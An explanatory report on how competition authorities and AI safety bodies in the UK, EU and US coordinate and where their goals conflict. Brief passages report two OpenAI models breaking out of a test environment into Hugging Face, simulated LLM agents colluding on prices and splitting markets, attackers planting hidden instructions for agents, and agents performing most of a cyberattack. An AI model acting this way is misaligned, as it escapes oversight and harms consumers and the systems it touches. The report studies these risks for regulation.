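# How AI safety bodies and competition authorities work together, and what happens when their goals conflict

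## What competition authorities and AI safety bodies do, and how they can be linked

Competition authorities are public bodies that enforce competition law (called antitrust in the United States), the rules that stop companies from shutting out their rivals or agreeing with them not to compete. Since late 2023, governments have also set up AI safety bodies to test advanced AI for serious harm or to supervise rules against it. The two kinds of body have separate laws, staffs and aims, but both now deal with the same few developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their aims often align. When they conflict, the outcome depends on which body has the power to decide, what the law lets it consider (its remit), and what it has to tell the other.

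### The three tools of competition law

The oldest tool is the ban on restrictive agreements, which forbids companies that should be competing from fixing prices, dividing up customers, limiting output or otherwise coordinating instead. The ban is in section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, and Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998. An informal understanding can be enough to break it. Competitors often write technical standards or do research together, which can be lawful, and each legal system has its own test for which cooperation is acceptable.

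A company can also break the law on its own by abusing a dominant position to keep others out, for instance by refusing rivals an essential input or forcing customers who want one product to take a second. Being large is lawful, and so is growing large by making a better product. Article 102 of the EU treaty and Chapter II of the British act ban this abuse, and section 2 of the Sherman Act covers similar conduct as monopolization. The EU and the UK have since added special regimes for the largest digital platforms, which impose duties before anyone has proved an abuse.

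In merger control, the authority predicts whether a takeover, or in some cases a large minority stake, would substantially reduce competition, and it can seek to stop the deal or attach conditions. The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can prohibit a merger themselves, subject to challenge in court, while the American authorities generally have to persuade a judge first. The Commission and the CMA can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking either of the two bans.

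### What the safety bodies do, and with what powers

Safety bodies do up to three jobs. Some test models. Their specialists get access to a system, often before its release, and try to draw out dangerous behaviour, such as useful help with a cyberattack. Some supervise compliance with legal duties, as a food or aviation regulator does. Nearly all advise their governments on what they find.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) researches the risks of advanced AI, and develops and tests ways to reduce them. The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that it has more than 100 technical specialists (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). AISI is not a regulator. It cannot compel any company to hand over a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Its access was interrupted in September 2026, when the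 White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

British law may soon change. On 12 October the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks, including through the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. It tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. In the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets it much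 more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalize those that refuse. Even on Smith's reading the power would go to the government, and four weeks after the amendment was tabled, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described an institute that could not compel anyone.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is in a weaker position. It is a division of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In June a House of Representatives committee advanced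 a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The wider testing arrangements are voluntary too, and largely secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalized a framework for evaluating advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

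The EU took a different approach. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission and has more than 125 staff, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. It enforces the part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, that covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers have had duties under those rules since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Office may demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it to do so (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The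 Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Office shares enforcement of the AI Act with national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Its power to question companies does not ensure that they volunteer information. In July 2026, shortly before the new powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports.

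| Place | Body | Job | Legal powers over companies | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | CMA | Competition | Demands information, fines, blocks mergers | Parliament and the courts; ministers give a general steer |
| UK | AISI | Testing, research, advice | None | Cabinet Office |
| EU | DG COMP, the Commission's competition department | Competition | Inspects, fines, blocks mergers (through Commission decisions) | The Commissioners; EU courts review |
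| EU | AI Office, inside the department DG CNECT | Supervising general-purpose models | Demands information, evaluates models, orders changes, fines (through the Commission) | The Commissioners; EU courts review |
| US | Antitrust Division, Justice Department | Competition | Investigates, sues, prosecutes cartels | The Attorney General |
| US | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Competition and consumer protection | Investigates, issues orders, sues | Congress and the courts; the president nominates its members |
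| US | CAISI | Testing and standards | None | Commerce Department |

### Kinds of link, from weakest to strongest

The standard legal account of how governments manage public bodies whose work overlaps is *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, by the American law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012). They use the term "shared regulatory space" rather than the usual "redundancy" because agencies more often each hold part of the authority over one larger problem than do the same thing twice. They judge ways of coordinating by efficiency, effectiveness and accountability. For example, they consider whether a tool saves regulators and companies money, brings in expertise, makes it harder for an industry to capture its regulator, or lets the public see who decided what.

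Links between these bodies start with informal contact, since officials phone each other and swap drafts whether or not a law requires it. One group of career officials from across the US government met regularly over lunch for twenty-five years to compare problems. Such contact costs almost nothing and builds a shared memory. But because it has no fixed membership or responsibilities, outsiders find it hard to identify, let alone evaluate.

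Agencies can put the arrangement in writing with a memorandum of understanding, which Freeman and Rossi consider perhaps the most widespread tool in the US government. Agencies use memoranda to divide jurisdiction, share information, run a common project, coordinate approvals or, more rarely, agree on policy. In 1954, for example, the Food and Drug Administration, a safety regulator, and the FTC, a competition authority, agreed that only one of them would act against a given company over prescription drug advertising, unless the public interest required otherwise. Memoranda are short, quick and flexible, but courts generally cannot enforce or review them. They were also hard to track in 2012, because no single database collected them. Their wording tends to be noncommittal. In the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), which summarizes a memorandum between the British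 and American safety institutes, the two sides "intend" to run at least one joint test and to share information as far as laws and contracts allow.

Standing forums add regular meetings and usually some staff. A modest example was the joint board of senior officials that the US environment and energy departments set up in 2009 to keep two energy-efficiency programmes from duplicating each other. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which joins four regulators, is larger. Members of a standing forum do not have to start afresh with each problem, but each keeps its own powers and can act without the others' agreement.

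The next step up is a legal duty to consult or report, and its strength depends heavily on the wording. Under the weakest statutes in the range Freeman and Rossi describe, an agency "may consult" others, which does little more than protect it from the argument that it had no right to. A stricter law makes consultation compulsory but leaves the agency free to disregard the advice. A still stricter one requires a public reply. When the US environment agency writes pesticide rules, for example, it must publish any timely comments from the agriculture and health departments along with its own response, and a court can later examine that reasoning. In hydropower licensing, the energy regulator must accept other agencies' recommendations unless it finds, with published reasons, that they conflict with the law. This gives the consulted agencies real influence, but the process becomes slower and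 starts to resemble a negotiation.

A duty that looks procedural can be even more binding. The US Endangered Species Act only requires agencies to consult the wildlife services, but an agency that ignores their advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so the advice can work as a veto. Coordination imposed by statute also has a constitutional drawback. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that it may blur the lines of accountability to the president. Perhaps for such reasons, most joint policymaking among US agencies is voluntary, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*.

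When decisions are joint, neither body can act without the other. One may need the other's consent, or the two may write a single rule together, as the US environment and road-safety agencies did for car emissions and fuel economy. Companies then face one set of requirements instead of two, but a disagreement between the bodies can block the decision entirely.

A legislature can go further and give both jobs to one body. Freeman and Rossi are sceptical of merging agencies as a general solution, because they think it will not remove the problems that overlap creates. They also see some benefit in separate agencies, which compete with one another and keep one another accountable. The two aims can still conflict inside a merged body, but a single leadership resolves the conflict, perhaps out of public view.

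The last way to link the bodies is direction from the centre of government, where a president or prime minister tells them what to do or brings them under closer control. This can break a deadlock that the agencies cannot, and Freeman and Rossi regard presidential leadership as crucial in the American system, within legal limits and at the risk of political controversy. The British and American governments have both recently moved this way on AI. In July 2026 the British prime minister created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government and moved AISI into the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister directly. In Washington, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the ABC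 News story fear that CAISI's findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect the change to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

This scheme needs some care when applied elsewhere, because Freeman and Rossi wrote about American federal agencies, most of which have their own legal powers and a president above them. AISI and CAISI have no enforcement decisions to share. They can give a competition authority evidence and advice, but they would need decision-making powers before they could make a joint decision in the strict sense. The AI Office already has such powers. Central direction is limited wherever the law keeps ministers out of a competition authority's individual cases, as it largely does with the CMA.

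### Where the two goals agree and where they conflict

Suppose that every hospital in a country runs its records and scheduling on one company's model. If the model has a serious flaw, or the company withdraws it overnight, all the hospitals are in trouble at once. A competition authority would want several suppliers so that hospitals could bargain over price and quality, and a safety body would want them so that a hospital could switch if one failed. Their goals agree here, provided that the suppliers are independent and do not all build on the same underlying model.

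Suppose two leading developers each find that their next model gives worrying help to people planning cyberattacks. Neither wants to delay its release alone and lose customers to the other, so they agree that both will wait six months. A safety body may see the delay as the time it needs to test the models and the developers need to fix them, but to a competition authority it looks like two rivals agreeing to keep a better product off the market. That is close to the kind of bargain the ban on restrictive agreements exists to prevent.

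## Voluntary cooperation between separate regulators: the United Kingdom

If those two developers did business in Britain, the CMA would decide whether their agreement was lawful, while AISI would probably know more than any other British body about whether the delay was needed. Britain handles such overlaps mostly through voluntary cooperation, with regulators keeping their own laws, staff and decisions. Their main forum is the DRCF, which does not include AISI. Its members are the CMA; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; Ofcom, which regulates communications and enforces the Online Safety Act; and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

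### Why keep the regulators apart

British ministers ask the CMA how it will handle AI but let it decide how to respond. Early in 2024, the departments for science (DSIT) and business (DBT) requested an update by 30 April on how the CMA would handle AI and the risks within its remit. They said the CMA was "best placed to determine" the update's "form and substance". The government also gives the CMA a general steer on its priorities. According to the CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026), the steer explicitly acknowledges the CMA's statutory independence.

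That independence matters most when the government has a stake in the outcome. Ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, and AISI needs the same companies to keep giving it access to their models. If the CMA needed AISI's agreement before acting against one of them, it would depend on a Cabinet Office unit that has reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Separate regulators also keep separate expertise, and overseeing AI products takes a lot of it. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a large retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, books deliveries and pays refunds. The assistant raises questions for four regulators, and a single merged regulator would still need four teams to answer them. The ICO would want to know whether the assistant makes significant decisions about people, such as offering credit, without meaningful human involvement.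 If it recommends insurance, the retailer may need the FCA's authorization. If it searches several websites, it could count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, and Ofcom would expect the provider to assess the risk of illegal content. The CMA would look at refunds, unfair contract terms and whether the assistant was exchanging commercially sensitive information with competitors.

Voluntary cooperation can also start quickly, because regulators don't have to wait for Parliament. The four regulators had their forum running within a year of its launch. By contrast, the CMA had around 70 people in a "shadow" unit for its new digital markets regime in April 2024, but they didn't get their powers until January 2025.

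The DRCF appeals to companies because it is supposed to explain how the regimes fit together, so that a firm does not get one reading of its duties from the ICO and another from the CMA. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, wrote in her foreword to the forum's *2025/26 Workplan* (2025) that digital technologies "transcend traditional boundaries and remits", which makes the rules harder to follow. The forum suits the government's wider approach to AI, which since a 2023 white paper has left most regulation to existing sector regulators working from common principles.

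### How the DRCF works

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom founded the forum in June 2020, according to its terms of reference, though the FCA dates the launch to July. The FCA began as an observer and became a full member in April 2021.

The DRCF has no legal existence of its own. Its members described it in their founding document as "not a decision-making body". Under its terms of reference, it gives members no formal advice or direction, and each remains accountable for its own functions. As a result, people who answer the forum's current call for evidence on AI are legally submitting their replies to each of the four regulators separately, even though they send them to a single Ofcom email address.

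The forum has its own chief executive, Kate Jones, and the head of one of its members serves as chair. Cardell took the chair for 2025/26. Few figures for the forum's funding are public. The DRCF's *News & Events* page records one of them, £800,000 received in September 2025 to build a "one-stop-shop" library of digital regulation.

Each year's programme starts with a public call for suggestions. The forum opened the call for its 2025/26 workplan in October 2024 and got 47 responses, about half of them from industry and most of the rest from civil society and academia. Other regulators sent 6% of the responses and government sent 2%. Respondents asked for consistent regulation of AI, more work on AI assurance (checking that a system does what its maker claims) and the involvement of more regulators. The members chose their projects and published the plan in April. They carried all the suggestions,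 including those they hadn't used, into the next year's planning.

In that plan the DRCF committed to finding and resolving "any points of conflict" in how the four regimes apply to AI. It can resolve them only if the regulators agree. For example, the CMA might want a dominant company to share user data with rivals, while the ICO believes that sharing it would break data protection law. The forum can bring their officials together and publish any common position they reach. If they do not reach one, the forum cannot decide whose remit prevails or stop either regulator from acting, and the company may have to go to court.

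Parliament has set stricter arrangements for some regulators. Under a system called concurrency, the CMA shares its competition powers with sector regulators, including Ofcom for communications and the Civil Aviation Authority for airports and air traffic services. The CMA must by law report on how this works, and its *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) is the twelfth such report. Concurrency determines who applies competition law in a sector, but not how any of these bodies should weigh competition against other goals.

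Regulators can also drop voluntary plans without breaching a duty. The forum's 2024/25 workplan included an update to the CMA and the ICO's 2021 joint statement. The two regulators dropped the update when the timetable for new data protection legislation changed.

### What the forum has done on AI

The AI and Digital Hub was the most direct test of the promise to give businesses one answer. According to Whittaker's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI*, the service opened in April 2024 and offered free, informal advice to innovators whose questions crossed regulators' boundaries. In its report on the pilot, the DRCF counted 30 applications, despite a marketing campaign by an outside agency. The regulators gave full responses to 9 organizations and some help to another 11. The other 10 did not meet the entry criteria or did not proceed, for instance because the applicant stopped engaging.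 The regulators also published eight anonymized case studies, which may have helped other firms, but nine full responses in a pilot year is a small result for four national regulators.

The forum did not make the service permanent. The service's successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, takes one subject at a time and began with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. The hub collects views from companies but does not advise them. The DRCF said in its *Call for Views* that the regulators were "not planning to provide advice or guidance". The companies that took part told the DRCF that data protection rules can be time-consuming to navigate and that small firms in particular need clarity from regulators, a need much like the one the pilot had been trying to meet.

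Cooperation among the regulators' own staff has gone further. The forum runs an internal group where they learn from one another how to audit AI systems. A session in November 2025 compared the statutory powers each regulator has to investigate a firm's AI, and one in March 2026 covered how to use formal information requests to get useful answers (DRCF, 2026). Later sessions are due to cover testing on live systems and on synthetic data, including how to get access to systems and datasets. The group is open to regulators outside the forum and plans to invite other experts.

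This part of the DRCF's work is the closest to AISI's own. AISI has specialists who test advanced models but lacks the regulators' compulsory powers. Its staff could take part as invited experts without a change to the membership rules. DRCF members also share notes on their own use of AI. The CMA, for example, has built an AI agent that looks for misleading price displays online.

The DRCF also meets with regulators outside its membership, though less often. In April 2024 the CMA (2024) reported that the DRCF was hosting quarterly roundtables with 11 non-member regulators. These roundtables partly address the complaint that four regulators are too few for a technology used everywhere, but they don't commit the participants to any action.

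The forum's most substantial recent work on AI is *The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March 2026. It draws on workshops between the four regulators, a call for evidence and a review of research, and includes a notice that it does not state any member's policy.

On competition, the DRCF warned that network effects and data advantages could let one or a few firms dominate, and that companies which build an agent deep into their work may find it hard to change supplier. Consumers who leave their shopping to an assistant may stop comparing offers, and sellers would then compete to be chosen by the assistant instead of offering the best product or price. The paper also reviews experiments in which AI agents colluded without being told to. In simulated markets, agents built on language models repeatedly settled on prices above the competitive level and held them there, even when conditions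 were noisy. In other experiments, the agents divided markets among themselves. All these results come from controlled or simulated settings, and the DRCF described them as an emerging evidence base.

The paper also covers many safety issues. Firms should define when an agent must stop and ask a person for approval. They should keep logs of what each agent did, limit its access to data, and watch for hidden instructions that attackers plant in web pages or emails. The paper describes a recent cyberattack in which the attackers had agents do 80% to 90% of the work. But the DRCF left out "broader societal and environmental concerns", saying they fall outside its members' remits. The paper therefore largely excludes the most severe risks AISI studies, except where they are also cybersecurity or consumer problems.

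Two of its findings are in tension. According to the chapter on markets, common technical protocols that let agents from different makers work together help customers avoid dependence on one supplier. According to the discussion of cybersecurity, growing connections between agents give attackers more ways in. A regulator deciding whether to make a company open its system would have to weigh the benefit to customers against the security risk. The paper discusses them separately, which is understandable in a document that four bodies with different duties had to agree on.

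It also did not give companies the single answer many of them wanted. Respondents asked the regulators to clarify who is legally responsible when an error passes from one agent to another across several firms. The four regulators replied, in effect, that existing law still applies and that using an agent does not relieve a firm of its duties. Each then set out its own regime. This reply is accurate and useful to a company new to the subject, but it does not settle how responsibility is divided among the firms.

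The paper's timeline is also a fair test of the claim that voluntary cooperation is fast. The DRCF's yearly planning cycle is quicker than most legislation but slow for this technology. Respondents proposed agentic AI as a subject in the call that opened in October 2024, the DRCF adopted it in April 2025, and the paper came out on schedule seventeen months after the call. By then the DRCF still described the most autonomous kinds of agent as largely theoretical.

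The current programme is closer to AISI's subject. The DRCF (2026) said in its 2026/27 workplan that it would study consumers' attitudes to AI risk, review the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and coordinate members' research through a "Research Lab". MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026) also highlighted this focus on AI, along with joint work on online harms and continued promotion of economic growth.

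The study of attitudes began with the DRCF's *Call for Input* (2026) on 3 June. It has 28 questions in two parts. The first part, open until July, asked how far consumers will accept risks in return for benefits such as lower costs and saved time. Its examples of risk range from unauthorized purchases and price spikes caused by colluding agents to AI that gains capabilities or influence faster than people can control or oversee it. The second part, open until September, asked what tools could keep risk at a level consumers find tolerable without unduly restricting AI. It raised the possibility of requiring firms to deliver good outcomes, as the FCA already does in finance, and asked whether regulators can define "tolerable" risk at all.

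Loss of control over AI, which had little place in the March paper, appeared in the forum's questions about nine weeks later, but as a matter of consumer opinion. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected in its response that attitudes are a poor guide to harm, because people who dislike automated decisions in principle are not necessarily more likely to suffer from them. The objection has some merit, and consumers may also be unworried by a danger that only specialists can measure. The four regulators can use a survey to learn what the public will tolerate, but they would need evidence of the kind AISI produces to judge how likely a model is to escape its developer's control.

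### The CMA's principles and the edge of its remit

The CMA has its own framework for AI, which predates most of this work. It proposed a set of principles for foundation models (large models trained on vast amounts of data, which other products build on) in September 2023 and revised them in April 2024. There are six:

| Principle | What the CMA wants to see |
|---|---|
| Access | Developers can get data, computing power, expertise and funding without undue restriction |
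| Diversity | Customers have a variety of models to choose from, both open and closed |
| Choice | Customers can switch between services or combine them, and take their data with them |
| Fair dealing | No firm shuts out rivals, for instance by favouring its own products or bundling them |
| Transparency | Businesses and consumers have the right information about a model's risks and limitations |
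| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for the outputs and for the parts of the chain they control |

The CMA can only urge companies to follow its six principles, though it can act against companies that break competition or consumer law. It intended the principles to complement the government's five principles for AI, but the first of those, "safety, security and robustness", has no counterpart in the CMA's list. The closest is transparency, under which a developer should tell customers what a model gets wrong. That may help a business avoid an unsuitable model, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model whose flaws it had disclosed.

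In the update that ministers had requested, published on 29 April 2024, the CMA explained the gap by saying that its remit is competition and consumer protection. The use of AI, it added, also raises questions about data protection, security, copyright and safety. It said it was "acutely aware" of these "parallel issues" and considered it imperative to stay connected with other regulators as policy developed. The partners it described were the DRCF, the ICO, international networks of competition and consumer authorities, and the government. The CMA promised to keep safety in view, but did not commit to giving it any particular weight in a case or to consulting a safety body before deciding one.

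The update does show where the two goals support each other. The CMA argued that diversity and choice make the economy more resilient by avoiding over-dependence on a handful of firms, the danger in the hospital example. It also wants competition to be an explicit aim of the government's AI policy.

Under the digital markets law that took effect in January 2025, the CMA can observe, and where appropriate test, the systems of companies it has designated as having strategic market status, which means substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. AISI, by contrast, can test a model only if the developer agrees. The CMA's power exists to protect competition and consumers, so the CMA could not use it simply to find out whether a model helps people build weapons. Its data and technology unit employed more than 80 people in 2024, enough to make some use of the power.

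The update also promised a joint statement with the ICO on how competition, consumer and data protection law interact in foundation models. The result seems to have been narrower. A publication on open and closed access models appeared in March 2025, about eleven months later, and is very probably the promised work in its final form. The DRCF's 2025/26 workplan describes it as clarifying how the three areas of law interact for businesses that develop or deploy the technology. The publication is a good example of what two willing regulators, both DRCF members, can do without new law where their remits overlap.

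### Memoranda and the limits on sharing information

Outside the forum, regulators cooperate through memoranda of understanding, usually between bodies that do similar work. The CMA has memoranda with the ICO and with the sector regulators that share its competition powers. In 2020 it joined a cooperation framework with the competition authorities of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Safety institutes have built their own network through memoranda, including a British–American one in 2024 and a British–Australian one in 2026.

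On 23 July 2024 the heads of the CMA, the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC, together with the European commissioner for competition, published a joint statement on competition in generative AI. Each authority kept full control of its own decisions. They were concerned that a few firms might control essential inputs such as specialized chips, that large digital companies might extend their existing market power into AI, and that investments and partnerships between leading firms might steer the market. They endorsed fair dealing, interoperability (the ability of different companies' products to work together) and choice. They also warned that they would closely scrutinize claims that interoperability requires sacrificing privacy or security. No safety body signed the statement, although a safety body might have evidence about such security claims.

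A memorandum between a competition authority and a safety institute could set out who contacts whom and how often, but it could not override the legal limits on what each may disclose. For the CMA, Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 covers information about a business that it obtains while carrying out its competition, merger, market or consumer functions. Section 237 forbids the CMA to disclose this information while the business exists, unless the act permits it. An official who breaks this rule commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

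The act allows the CMA to disclose information with the consent of those concerned, to carry out its own statutory functions, or to help another body carry out functions given to it by the act or one of a list of other statutes. Even then, the CMA must consider whether disclosure would be against the public interest or would significantly harm a company's legitimate interests, and whether it is necessary for its purpose.

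These provisions suit regulators with their own statutes. AISI has no statute or statutory functions, so the provision for helping another body does not readily fit it. The CMA could ask the company for consent, or it could consult AISI for the CMA's own purposes, such as when its staff need a specialist to explain how a model behaves. But if the CMA found internal documents during a merger review suggesting that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result, passing them to AISI simply because AISI ought to know would be much harder to justify under Part 9 than using them in the CMA's own case.

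Different limits apply to information held by AISI. Developers show AISI their models by agreement, so what it may pass on depends mainly on the terms of those agreements and the general law of confidence. AISI also has a practical reason for caution, because some developers would tell it less if they believed the information could be used in a competition case, and it cannot compel them to disclose more. The CMA can demand documents directly from a company it is investigating, so it does not need AISI as an informant. AISI may be more useful to it as a source of general technical advice.

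### The missing member

The obvious objection to the British arrangement is that its main forum, the DRCF, does not include AISI, the body that knows most about AI safety. Under its terms of reference, the DRCF is open to independent public bodies "with statutory powers for regulating digital services". AISI does not qualify because it has no such powers and, as part of the Cabinet Office, is not independent. The amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not obviously change this, since any new powers would go to the government, which is not an independent regulator.

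An earlier parliamentary complaint about the forum concerned digital regulation in general. In December 2021, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report *Digital regulation: joined-up and accountable* called for the forum to have a statutory basis, with duties on its members to cooperate and a means of resolving conflicts between them. The committee was concerned that voluntary cooperation may fail just when regulators disagree, which is when companies and the public most need it.

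The DRCF's published response emphasised the support it had received. In a later policy paper, the DRCF noted that both the committee and the government department then in charge of digital policy had "highlighted" its important role. Governments since then have not given it a statutory basis, whereas the EU's High-Level Group is based in legislation. In its June 2026 call for evidence, the forum still said that it was not a standalone legal entity.

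The forum's terms of reference contain the better argument for leaving it as it is, which is that each member is accountable to Parliament and the courts for applying the laws Parliament gave it. If the forum could order the CMA to drop a case because Ofcom or the ICO objected, it would be hard to tell who was responsible for the decision, including for a company that wanted to challenge it. A statutory duty to consult and give reasons would avoid most of this problem, since the CMA would still decide. It would take some time and probably make informal talks somewhat less frank, but it would leave a public record of what each regulator had advised.

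A statutory DRCF with the same four members would still lack anyone able to judge whether a model is dangerous. AISI could fill that gap without legislation by joining as an observer, as the FCA did before it became a full member. The forum already opens its roundtables to other regulators and its audit group to outside experts. Observer status would give AISI regular contact with the CMA and three other bodies that can compel companies to answer questions.

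The members might reasonably hesitate, because AISI reports to ministers and a regulator may not want the Cabinet Office present when officials discuss companies they might investigate. The forum could deal with that by keeping live cases off the agenda, as Part 9 would often require anyway. AISI would then bring general evidence about what models can do, and the CMA could explain which kinds of safety agreement between rivals are likely to concern it. In an actual case, such as an agreement between two developers to hold back their models for six months, the CMA would still decide whether to ask for AISI's opinion and how much weight to give it.

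## Legal duties to report and cooperate: the European Union

The CMA and the ICO could drop the update to their 2021 joint statement because no law obliged them to write it. The EU requires some cooperation of this kind by law. National bodies that inspect AI systems under the AI Act have to tell competition authorities about anything they find that might be relevant to competition law.

The best argument for a legal duty is that voluntary cooperation tends to fail when it matters most. An inspector who depends on a company's openness may not want to be the source of a competition case against it, and under a voluntary arrangement she can stay silent without giving a reason. A duty removes that choice, and it still applies after officials who got on well with each other have left.

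Officials usually need a legal basis for passing on business secrets. The CMA, for example, would need one under Part 9 of the Enterprise Act to send a developer's documents to AISI. A statute that orders officials to disclose information also gives them that basis, which a memorandum cannot do.

Courts can also enforce a legal duty. If the authorities in one country never sent a report, the Commission could take that country to the Court of Justice of the EU for failing to apply EU law. A single omitted fact is much harder to pursue, because the competition authority will not know it is missing. The duty's effect therefore depends heavily on its wording, which is modest in the EU.

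### Two departments of one Commission

At EU level, the safety body and the competition authority are both part of the European Commission. The AI Office sits in DG CNECT, the department for digital policy, while DG COMP runs competition cases. The two departments answer to different commissioners, but all the commissioners make major decisions together, such as whether to fine a company. The departments also jointly enforce the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on the very large platform companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Officials from both departments therefore already work together in dealing with some of the companies whose models the AI Office supervises.

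The Commission created the AI Office in early 2024, before the AI Act became law. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) requires the Office to work with other relevant departments. It specifically mentions the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, for help with testing models, but does not name DG COMP.

DG COMP is involved indirectly. When an AI system falls under other legislation that the Commission enforces, "such as" the DMA or the Digital Services Act (DSA, the EU's law on online platforms and their content), the Office must ensure that enforcement of that law is "fully coordinated" with enforcement of the AI Act. If a gatekeeper builds an AI assistant into its search engine, for example, the officials working on the DMA and the AI Act must coordinate, and some of the DMA officials belong to DG COMP. The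 duty applies less clearly to an ordinary abuse-of-dominance case, because competition law governs what companies do, and few lawyers would describe an AI system as falling within its scope. The words "such as" do leave room for a broader reading.

The decision also gives the Office two tasks close to DG COMP's field. The Office must monitor how AI markets develop, and it must set up forums where developers cooperate on best practice, in line with competition rules. These forums will bring competitors together, and nothing in the decision exempts what they agree there from competition law. The Office therefore has a practical reason to ask DG COMP beforehand what they may discuss.

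Otherwise, the AI Office follows the Commission's internal procedures, under which a department drafting a decision consults the other departments with a legitimate interest in it. DG COMP can therefore comment on a draft AI Office decision that would affect competition, and the AI Office can comment on a draft competition decision about a model developer. This gives each a more regular say in the other's work than the CMA and AISI have. But outsiders rarely see these exchanges, and if the departments disagree, the commissioners can settle the dispute without publishing what either advised.

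### What national inspectors must report

The explicit duty to report falls on market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether AI systems sold or used in their country obey the AI Act. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 74* requires them to report annually any information from their inspections that "may be of potential interest" for applying EU competition law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026 but left this duty unchanged.

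The reports go to the Commission and to the "relevant" national competition authorities. The article doesn't define "relevant" or specify which Commission department should receive the report. An inspector would presumably report first to the competition authority in her own country. That may be enough, because a separate EU regulation on competition enforcement lets the Commission and national competition authorities share confidential information and use it as evidence.

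"May be of potential interest" is a very low threshold. Inspectors do not have to suspect a breach, define a market or show that a company is dominant. This makes sense, since most of them will be specialists in product safety or data protection. They still have to recognize a clause or pattern that would interest a competition lawyer, but the duty covers only what they come across in their normal work, so they don't have to look for competition problems.

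The scope of the duty is unclear in two respects. The reports concern EU competition law, which certainly includes the bans on restrictive agreements and abuse of dominance. Whether it includes the DMA is doubtful, because the DMA's drafters described its aim as complementary to that of competition law but different from it. The duty is also part of an older one, in the EU's general regulation on product inspections, to record the results of in-depth checks in a shared database. A cautious authority could conclude that it need only report what it learned in an in-depth check, although the reference to "any information" from market surveillance favours a wider reading.

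The Commission's original proposal and the European Parliament's version both required authorities to report "without delay", but the final law requires them to report "annually". An authority can combine the competition report with its annual report to the Commission on banned uses of AI. Under the same article, however, national authorities that supervise certain banks should report information of potential interest for banking supervision to the European Central Bank "without delay".

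Information also flows in only one direction, from the inspector to the competition authority. A competition authority has no right under Article 74(2) to ask an inspector for a document. Nor does it have to tell the inspector what became of a report, or warn her if its own investigation turns up a dangerous AI system. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have much stronger rights under Article 77. They can request documents that they need for their work, and the market surveillance authority must supply them without undue delay, if necessary by getting them from the company. If the documents are not enough, they can ask for technical tests of a high-risk system. In 2026 the Omnibus added a duty for these bodies and market surveillance authorities to cooperate closely and exchange information with each other, but it left the link to competition authorities unchanged.

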